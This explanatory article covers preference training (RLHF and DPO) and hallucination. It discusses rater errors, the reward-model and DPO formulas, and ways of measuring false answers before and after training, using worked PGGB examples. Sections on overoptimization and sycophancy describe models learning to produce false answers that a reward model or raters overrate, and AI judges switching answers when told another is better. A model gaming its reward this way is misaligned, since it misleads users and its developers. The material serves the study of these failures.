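| Paid raters | Usually someone else | Raters with time, sources and relevant knowledge | Selection, instructions, time and test items |
| Users of a product | The user | Users who know the subject or can try the answer out | When to ask and what buttons to show |
| Public comparison site | The visitor | Visitors who ask about things they know | Very little, unless the developer runs the site |

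### Fluency, confidence and a friendly tone

Raters who don't check an answer's facts have to go by how it sounds. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave them false information as highly as a curt one that was correct.

The users who rated the two systems equally may still have valued accuracy, because the systems also differed in style and the users may have valued eloquence about as much. Even so, if ratings like these became comparisons, the false answer would win about half the time, and the reward model would learn nothing about truth from those pairs. The study collected ratings, though, and people who see a true and a false answer side by side may notice the conflict and wonder which is right.

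A friendly style can have a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which 477 people believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Because every answer was false, the experiment didn't test whether the style would raise trust in true answers just as much. If it did, raters would still be poor at telling true answers from false ones. Yazan and colleagues also found that warmth made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers.

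Asking raters whether an answer is informative doesn't prevent them from rewarding false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot told to argue either for or against it. Those whose chatbot promoted the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative than those whose chatbot debunked it, and they came away trusting AI more. The chatbots were told to persuade and allowed to lie, so this is a harsher test than an ordinary hallucination, and no participant compared the two sides. The result still matters for pairwise feedback because people very often prefer an answer for being more informative.

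Confidence has a less uniform effect. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot*, a small study of 24 people, reports that on average participants found confident answers more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded sure. But some lost trust when it seemed too assertive, especially if it couldn't back up its answers, and some thought it more honest when it admitted uncertainty. A developer with enough raters who value that honesty could train a model to say "I don't know".

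### When raters defend a choice they did not make

Wu used an effect called choice blindness to test how well raters' explanations show that they have thought about their choices. Psychologists first demonstrated the effect with photographs of faces. People chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most of them then explained why they had picked the face they were handed.

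Wu's 50 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. After half of the choices, they saw the answer they had selected and had to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as their choice in the heading. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the participant's justification gave no sign that they had noticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four swaps.

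One participant had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, and picked one that mentioned Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer *is* a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon "and the sun". The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preference data is wrong, because Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary rating system would have saved the original choice correctly. The figure may also overstate how many people were fooled. The page had no labels and didn't show the pair again, and Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant wrote that this was not the answer they had picked. Some people may have noticed and said nothing, perhaps because they took it for a fault in the website. In a questionnaire afterwards,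 nine people described the swaps although they had not objected to any at the time. Some justifications also matched the original answer better than the one on the page.

The experiment shows that a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that the rater examined the answer. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is a better indication of how stable the choices are. The original researchers and their raters had agreed 63% of the time. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset of general conversations, many of which have no single right answer, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone missed a fact.

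AI judges have a different weakness. Wu asked 15 models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and added that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched to that answer 91% of the time. Developers who use AI judges should therefore keep any hint of a preferred answer out of the instructions.

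### Helping raters check, and what it costs

The simplest way to help raters catch more errors is to give them more time, but this is expensive. Ten thousand comparisons take about 330 hours at two minutes each and 2,500 hours at fifteen. A developer can save most of the difference by reserving the long checks for prompts that need them. Questions, summaries and requests to extract information made up about a fifth of InstructGPT's comparison prompts. Spending fifteen minutes on those and two on the rest would take about 770 hours, although checking some essays and advice would add to that. More time also doesn't help raters who don't know what to look for, as in the experiment where people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries.

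Raters can check answers against linked sources, provided they open them. In the health experiment, some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while others had a button to verify it, and some of those had to click it. Only participants who clicked the button trusted the chatbot less, and the icon alone had no effect. When checking was optional, nearly half did it, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with. Developers can hold paid raters to a stricter standard by requiring them to paste in the sentence that supports or contradicts the answer, which is slower but lets a second person inspect the evidence.

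A link can also add unwarranted credibility. The participants in Aalborg could see Google's top search result next to the chatbot's answer, and many trusted Google more even when both gave the same answer. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but a second chatbot can repeat the first one's mistake.

Expert raters can catch errors that general readers would not suspect, and they need less time to do it. They also cost more per hour, are harder to find, and are experts only in their own field, so a cardiologist has no advantage in judging answers about PGGB. It makes sense to send experts the pairs that general raters marked "cannot tell", along with a random sample of the pairs they felt sure about, because general raters don't mark a pair "cannot tell" when they are confident but wrong.

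A separate question about accuracy records a rater's view of the facts, which an overall preference can hide. *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2023) uses a checklist on which raters mark factual errors separately from grammar, repetition, relevance, formatting and other faults. The checklist also has a box for refusing a reasonable request, which raters may well tick for an honest "I don't know" unless they are instructed not to. The accuracy question takes raters only a few more seconds, but their answer is still an opinion. They need a third option, "not checked", or many will mark a plausible answer as accurate because they saw nothing wrong with it.

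A developer can check how good those opinions are by hiding test pairs among the ordinary work. In each pair, one answer is true and the other contains an error, and someone has confirmed the facts beforehand. The test gives the rater's false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers the rater accepts as right. If a rater approves 15 of 50 false answers, the rate is 30%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Narrowing that range takes more test pairs, each of which uses paid time without producing a new comparison.

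The test errors also have to resemble the model's own. A rater who catches every misspelt capital city may still approve a false answer such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". The best test items are therefore false answers that the current model gave and someone has since checked. These items go out of date as the model changes, so someone has to keep replacing them.

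## Turning choices into a trained model

RLHF and DPO are the two main ways to train a language model on comparisons. Both use the same formula for how people choose, and neither includes a term for whether an answer is true.

The PGGB question can illustrate the effect with made-up figures. Suppose that right after supervised fine-tuning, a model gives the correct expansion, the Production Guild of Great Britain, 70% of the time and "Perfect Guard Group Buy" the other 30%. Raters compare the two answers many times, mostly without looking anything up, and choose the false one 62% of the time.

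### Scores from choices

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each answer a score. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here *r*(A) is the score of answer A, and exp(−*z*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −*z*. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

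The developer knows the choices and works backward to the scores. The group buy's score exceeds the Guild's by the natural logarithm of the odds, log(0.62/0.38), which is about 0.49. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the predicted choices, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

The 62% produces the same gap whether every rater wavered between the two answers or 38% of them looked up PGGB and always chose the Guild.

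### Training the reward model

Raters can't compare every answer a model might write, so the reward model must estimate scores for answers that nobody has judged. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model from a supervised model with 6 billion, partly because reward model training was sometimes unstable at the larger size.

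Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data. For one comparison, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))

The logistic function turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one. The developer averages this loss over all the comparisons.

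In the PGGB example, equal scores give an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 0.49 in favour of the group buy lowers it to 0.664, the minimum. Widening the gap to 2 raises it to 0.887, because the 38% of choices that went to the Guild then add much more to the loss. If there were only one comparison of the two answers, there would be no opposing choices, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, so the reward model had to learn from similar pairs how reliable each choice was. It also memorized its training data after a single pass until the researchers began processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

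To test how well reward models predict the choices of new people, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The raters themselves agreed about 73% of the time, so these results are respectable. But they measure only how well the models predict approval. In the PGGB example, a reward model that always ranked the group buy first would get the fact wrong every time and still predict 62% of the choices, the best possible result.

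### RLHF and the KL penalty

Once the reward model is trained, the language model can be trained on prompts that no rater has seen. At this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts without any human rankings. The training program scores each new answer with the reward model, then subtracts a penalty if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, a copy of the language model saved before preference training. It then updates the language model to make answers with high final scores more likely.

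InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how fast the model changes. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

Over many prompts, the training tries to maximize:

average reward − *β* × KL(new model, reference model)

The number *β* (beta) sets the size of the KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. If the probabilities haven't changed, the KL is zero.

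If the Guild's score is 0, the group buy's is 0.49 and *β* is 1, a model that doesn't change has an average reward of 0.147 and no penalty. If it gives the group buy 75% of the time, its average reward rises to 0.368, but the penalty is 0.430, so the total is below zero. The total is highest, at 0.174, when the model gives the group buy about 41% of the time.

There is a formula for this best compromise:

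new probability = old probability × exp(reward / *β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. With *β* at 1, the group buy's 30% is multiplied by exp(0.49), or 1.63, to give 49%, while the Guild's 70% stays the same. These add up to 119%, so *Z* is 1.19, and dividing both by it gives 41% and 59%. With *β* at 0.25, the multiplier is about 7.1, and the group buy's probability rises to 75%.

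If 62% of choices had gone to the true answer instead, the same formula would have reduced the hallucination rate:

| Raters' choices | False answers before training | KL penalty of 1 | KL penalty of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% for the false answer | 30% | 41% | 75% |
| 62% for the true answer | 30% | 21% | 6% |

A smaller penalty lets training push the model further towards whatever the raters favoured, true or false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for when such a bias grows. The percentages in the table are ideal values that real training only approaches, and a real model also gives many other answers.

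### DPO

RLHF involves training a second model and repeatedly sampling answers from the first. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a developer can avoid both by using the ideal solution in reverse. If a reward determines how much each probability should change, then the change in a probability reveals the reward. Rearranging the formula gives:

reward = *β* × log(new probability / old probability) + *β* × log *Z*

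*Z* is a problem because calculating it means adding up every answer the model could possibly write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and *Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(*β* × log[*π*(winner) / *π*ref(winner)] − *β* × log[*π*(loser) / *π*ref(loser)])

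Here *π* is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and *π*ref is the reference model's probability for the same answer. Every quantity in the formula is now easy to calculate. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the updates are largest where the model's implied ranking most strongly contradicts the rater's choice.

With the PGGB figures, DPO reaches the same result by a different method. When the probability of the group buy answer rises from 30% to 41%, the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.32. For the Guild answer, which falls from 70% to 59%, it is −0.17. The difference is 0.49, the gap at which the group buy answer is chosen 62% of the time. With a penalty of 0.25, the ideal DPO result is again 75% false answers.

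In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. These comparisons measured preference, so they don't show which method produces fewer false statements.

DPO can make both the winner and the loser less likely, a weakness that the two-answer example doesn't show. This can happen because the loss depends on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. With *β* at 1, the loss is just as low if the group buy drops from 30% to 3% and the Guild from 70% to 4.3%. The other 92.7% goes to answers that no rater compared, which could be honest admissions of ignorance or new inventions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes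 this problem, known as preference displacement, but adds that its practical impact is not well understood.

### When to choose which

DPO suits a developer who has a good set of comparisons and limited computing power. It is simpler to set up and cheaper to run, which makes it easier to experiment with. The textbook lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with it or a variant. *OffSeeker* (2026), a system that carries out long research tasks, was also trained with DPO to avoid the high cost of reinforcement learning. Its developers had their model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, and paired the best two with the worst two, which gave them about 21,000 comparisons.

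RLHF is worth the extra expense if the developer has many more prompts than comparisons, since the reward model can score new answers to all of them. A separate reward model is also easier to inspect. Before using it to train the language model, the developer can give it pairs of true and false answers and count how often it ranks the false one higher. In the PGGB example, this check would have exposed the problem while the hallucination rate was still 30%.

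The choice of algorithm may matter less than the debate about it suggests. According to the textbook, the starting model and the data matter far more. Whether the comparisons involve the current model's answers does make a large difference.

### Old comparisons and fresh ones

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning the developer collects all the comparisons before training and never adds to them. As the model changes, its answers become less like the ones the raters saw. If it stops generating "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and starts generating an invented battery standard, the old comparisons include no rater judgments of that standard.

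In online training, the model keeps generating new answers, and a person or an automated system judges them. RLHF with PPO is online in this sense, though the reward model may be out of date. A developer can also run DPO online by sampling pairs of answers from the current model and labelling them during training.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For mathematics, a verifier marked each answer right or wrong. For general requests, an existing reward model ranked the answers. GPT-4 later judged the results on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers.

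| Training method | Correct on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO with the answering model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO with the answering model updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Answers from a recently updated model clearly helped on both tests, but the model didn't have to be updated at every training step. Updating it every 10 steps worked nearly as well, and on the mathematics test even every 100 steps was enough. This matters to a developer who pays people for comparisons, because human raters can't keep pace with every step.

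However, no human judged the answers during this training. The mathematics result shows that fresh answers are useful when a verifier checks them. The AlpacaEval result shows only that they help a model score well with its judges, and well-written false answers could also score well.

Part of the advantage may come from the separate model that labels the new answers. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) found in controlled experiments that this explicit preference model was a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. Zhang therefore proposes training such a model on the existing comparisons and using its estimates for offline training. In the PGGB example, the language model would then learn from an estimate of 62% instead of single recorded wins and losses.

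Fresh answers can also do harm if the judge can't assess them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested a version of DPO in which a small, weak model supplies the preferences. The method worked consistently better offline, where the answers resembled those the weak model had learned to judge. A human rater has a similar problem when a model starts answering questions on subjects the rater knows nothing about.

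Developers have to go back to the raters to get fresh human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements on a mixture of summaries from the current model, the starting model, human writers and several simpler systems. The mixture lets the reward model learn about the latest answers as well as the older ones.

### Overoptimization

In the PGGB example, the reward model accurately recorded what the raters wanted, but the raters were wrong. Training can also go wrong when the raters are right, because the reward model makes its own mistakes. If training runs too long or with too small a penalty, the language model may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. The reward then keeps rising while the answers' real quality stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimization.

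Suppose that 62% of choices went to the Guild, so the reward model correctly scores it 0.49 above the group buy. But one time in a thousand, the model answers "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and adds an impressive invented reference. No rater has compared this answer, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 3. The ideal solution then gives these results:

| KL penalty | Average reward | Production Guild (true) | Group buy (false) | Polynomial Gaussian (false) |
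|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 78% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 73% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3% | 0.2% | 97% |

At first, training makes true answers more common, as intended. As the penalty shrinks, the once-rare mistake becomes dominant. The average reward is highest when nearly every answer is false, so a developer who looked only at the reward would choose the worst model in the table.

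Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting human judgements at that scale was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized language models against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

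The researchers also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The gold score followed the curve *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve that included a logarithm. Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

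DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven settings of the penalty. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, mostly rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model, and the smallest model overoptimized most. With small penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse.

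A DPO model's training loss and the share of comparisons it ranked correctly were poor indicators of the quality of its answers. A developer therefore can't tell from the usual training charts when to stop training.

### Keeping the training in check

The first guard is the KL penalty, and its right size depends on how much data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much real quality can improve, which grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Moving further from the reference model is therefore useful only if there are enough comparisons to support it. Each doubling of the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 more KL.

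Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable quality depends on the amount of data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve, which follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, fitted the results well. That square root grows by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data, which is rather discouraging. They haven't yet tested the law with human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the rewards.

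The penalty can't correct a wrong reward. If raters favour the group buy, every penalty setting leaves more than 30% of the model's answers false, and even a penalty of 10 gives 31%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends improving the reward instead. It also cites recent large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without a KL penalty. One of these used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a model of raters' preferences. Most RLHF systems still included the penalty in 2026, according to the textbook.

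The second guard is early stopping, in which the developer saves copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, and keeps the best one instead of the last. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, and it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

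Choosing the best checkpoint is the hard part. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that quality may start to decline while the reward is still climbing, so waiting for the reward to level off isn't safe. The choice needs evidence that wasn't used in training. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their checkpoints for general requests using about 470 held-out prompts, which guards against memorizing the training prompts. But they scored the answers with the same reward model they used in training, so any kind of answer it overrated would also have scored too highly on the new prompts.

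Held-out comparisons provide better evidence. The developer sets some prompts aside, has each checkpoint and the reference model answer them, and asks raters which answer they prefer. The answers have to be new because a reward model can predict old choices well and still score the trained model's answers inaccurately. In the example with the invented reference, raters who looked it up would reject the answer, and the developer would return to an earlier checkpoint or train again with a larger penalty.

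Even this safeguard fails when raters prefer the false answer. Suppose the new model answers "Perfect Guard Group Buy" 75% of the time and the original gives that answer 30% of the time. If raters still choose the false answer in 62% of mixed pairs and split evenly when the answers match, they will prefer the new model about 55% of the time. The developer would record an improvement, although the hallucination rate on this question has more than doubled. Detecting that increase requires counting false answers separately, on questions with known answers.

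## Measuring hallucination before and after preference training

To measure how preference training changed the hallucination rate, a developer needs to compare the model saved just before preference training with the one saved just after. Comparing the finished model with the pretrained one would also capture the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which can change the rate more than preference training does.

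### Running the test

The developer first chooses a fixed set of questions and keeps them out of training. The copies of the model from before and after preference training both answer every question, with the same instructions, access to tools, and amount of randomness in choosing words. Graders who don't know which copy wrote an answer then mark it as right, wrong or an abstention. The developer reports all three counts because a change in one can hide a change in another.

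Since both copies answer the same questions, the developer can also compare the two answers to each question. Suppose that out of 500 questions, 60 change from a wrong answer to a right one or an abstention, and 40 change in the opposite direction. The error rate has fallen by 4 percentage points, but the margin of error is also about 4 points, so the fall could easily be luck. Some answers would differ even if the developer tested the same copy twice. Asking each question several times reduces this noise.

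### When errors fall because the model stops answering

Imagine a model that answers 1,000 short factual questions before preference training and again after two alternative training runs.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 500 | 100 | 50% | 56% | 83% |
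| After run A | 200 | 250 | 550 | 25% | 56% | 31% |
| After run B | 380 | 250 | 370 | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Both runs halved the number of wrong answers. Run A did this only by making the model decline half of the questions it used to attempt, whether or not it knew the answer, so the share of its answers that were wrong stayed the same. Run B made the model decline mostly questions it would have got wrong, and the model gave only 20 fewer right answers.

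The last column ranks run A ahead of run B, which seems perverse. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates the hallucination rate this way in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance, and run A improves on it by turning right answers into abstentions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions. If each right answer counts +1 and each wrong one −1, the model scores −10 out of 100 before training, −5 after run A and +13 after run B.

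The definition matters just as much for real models. In OpenAI's published SimpleQA results, o4-mini answered 75% of all questions incorrectly, which was 76% of the questions it attempted and 99% of those it didn't answer correctly. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the same three figures are 26%, 54% and 33%. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) uses another definition, the share of questions unknown to the model that it answers incorrectly, so the developer first has to establish which questions the model doesn't know.

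### Supplied texts, long answers and common myths

Short questions test only what the model remembers. For summaries and other tasks with a supplied text, graders read the source and mark any answer that adds to it or contradicts it. The reported result is usually the share of answers with at least one such error, and this share depends on answer length. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported statement, about 10% of two-sentence summaries and 26% of six-sentence summaries will contain one. Preference training often makes answers longer, so a developer should compare answers of similar length or count errors per sentence.

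For longer factual answers, graders split the text into claims and check each one. In the biographies from Chen and colleagues' small model, about nine of 30 claims were correct, so around 70% were false. Suppose training shortens the biographies to ten claims, six of them correct. The share of false claims falls to 40%, but the reader gets three fewer facts. The share of biographies containing an error may not change, because both versions contain errors. A useful report therefore gives the number of correct claims as well as the share of false ones.

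TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, many of them about common myths, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" It has two forms, which researchers often confuse. In one, the model writes an answer, and a grader decides whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect score for truth. In the other form, the model picks from several options and cannot abstain. Neither form is a good measure of hallucination about obscure facts, such as the meaning of PGGB, because a model can reject a popular myth and still invent a meaning for an abbreviation. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

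### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A tester can read the confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, or ask the model to state it.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 12.5 points. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, but its confidence shows which answers are likely to be wrong. A developer can therefore have it abstain when its confidence is below a chosen threshold.

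Preference training can damage calibration because it shifts the model's probabilities toward answers that raters liked. In the earlier PGGB example, training with a weak KL penalty raised the probability of the false expansion from 30% to 75%, although the model had learned nothing new about the abbreviation.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the finished model was much less so. It had undergone both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the worse calibration.

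*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident wrong answers on a factual test after DPO. A model trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, gave 1,630 (7.32%), while a model trained on 3,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public conversation data gave 1,718 (7.72%). The paper concludes that loosely focused conversational data can do more damage to the reliability of a model's confidence. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a comparison between two trained models doesn't show how either differs from the model before DPO.

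### What happened to InstructGPT

The rate of made-up information fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT, but this comparison omits the supervised models in between. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the models, combines the results for all model sizes and gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised models and 17.2% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's rate is a little lower here than in the paper, but both figures are more than twice the supervised models' rate.

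So all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and models that then went through RLHF made up information more often than the supervised ones. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised model 73% of the time. That figure covers every kind of task, and only a small share of the tasks were summaries or questions about a supplied text.

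The comparison is still not a true before-and-after test. Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised comparison models on 16 passes through the example answers, but they started RLHF from different supervised models, trained on only two passes with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in. The hallucination rate of those starting models is unknown, so some of the difference may have existed before RLHF began. Answer length may also have contributed. On another test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised models were writing very short answers, which leave less room for invention.

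On TruthfulQA, the effect of RLHF depended on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues tested the largest models with a plain prompt and with one that also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. They tested both the standard InstructGPT version of RLHF, which mixed in pretraining text to keep the model from losing other skills, and a version without that text. Automated graders judged the answers.

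| Model | Plain prompt: true and informative | Plain prompt: true but uninformative | Plain prompt: false | Cautious prompt: true and informative | Cautious prompt: true but uninformative | Cautious prompt: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 3% | 72% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 24% | 49% | 21% | 65% | 15% |
| InstructGPT | 69% | 2% | 29% | 32% | 30% | 39% |
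| RLHF without pretraining text | 75% | 0% | 25% | 59% | 36% | 6% |

With the plain prompt, InstructGPT gave far fewer false answers than the supervised model and far more useful ones. With the cautious prompt, it gave more than twice as many false answers as the supervised model. The supervised model mostly followed the instruction to hold back, while InstructGPT answered more questions and got many of them wrong. InstructGPT's share of uninformative answers was 35 percentage points lower, but its share of true, informative answers was only 11 points higher, while its share of false answers was 24 points higher.

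The RLHF model trained without pretraining text gave the fewest false answers with either prompt. Both versions learned from the same comparisons, so the increase under the cautious prompt can't be a general effect of learning from comparisons. A developer who tested only InstructGPT, with only one of the prompts, could have concluded that RLHF makes models more truthful or less truthful, depending on the prompt.

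OpenAI's small 2019 check of summaries had a cleaner design. It compared a supervised model with the same model after preference training and found hardly any change in hallucination.

### *More RLHF, More Trust?*

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) ran a more systematic test in *More RLHF, More Trust?* They used four small open models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained them on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public collection, in which raters had judged conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. Nobody had selected the comparisons for factual accuracy.

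The researchers first trained each model on the winning answers with supervised fine-tuning, then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. They measured truthfulness at every stage with the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, in which the model chooses from four or five options.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods. This appears to be a relative drop, like the other averages in the paper, so a model that began at 40% would end at about 30%. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the answers raters had chosen, so the raters' preferences influenced the model before PPO or DPO began.

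An earlier version of the paper, published by Li and colleagues in 2024 with a partly different set of models, lists the accuracy at each stage:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

PPO lowered accuracy slightly further in both models, while the DPO models were more accurate than the supervised ones but less accurate than the originals. This suggests that the preference training method matters, although two models are limited evidence.

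The low scores also raise doubts about what the test measured. Random guessing among about five options should be right around 20% of the time. Pythia 2.8B scored well below that after supervised fine-tuning and PPO, and the smallest model in the study, with 70 million parameters, scored zero. A model that had only lost its knowledge would score near chance, so these models may have stopped answering in the required form, perhaps because they had learned to chat. If so, part of the 25% drop has little to do with believing or stating falsehoods.

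Li and colleagues tested models that were tiny by 2026 standards and had only basic training as assistants. They expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research suggests that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy in these respects. A similar pattern appeared in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), where ordinary DPO frequently raised the hallucination rate across seven models with up to 14 billion parameters.

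Preference training aimed at a specific kind of hallucination can reduce it. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using DPO to stop the model from trying to use tools, such as a search engine, when it had none available. The training ran for only 50 steps of 128 comparisons each, or 6,400 in all, with a modest KL penalty. The invented calls became less common, and results improved on every benchmark used. This case was unusually favorable because a simple program can decide which answer should win by checking the list of tools the model received, whereas no program can pick the true account of a medieval battle from the prompt alone.

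### Does imitation teach models to invent facts?

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who developed PPO, described two broad types of hallucination in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. One, according to The Decoder, is "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its own uncertainty. Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning encourages this behavior and that reinforcement learning can correct it.

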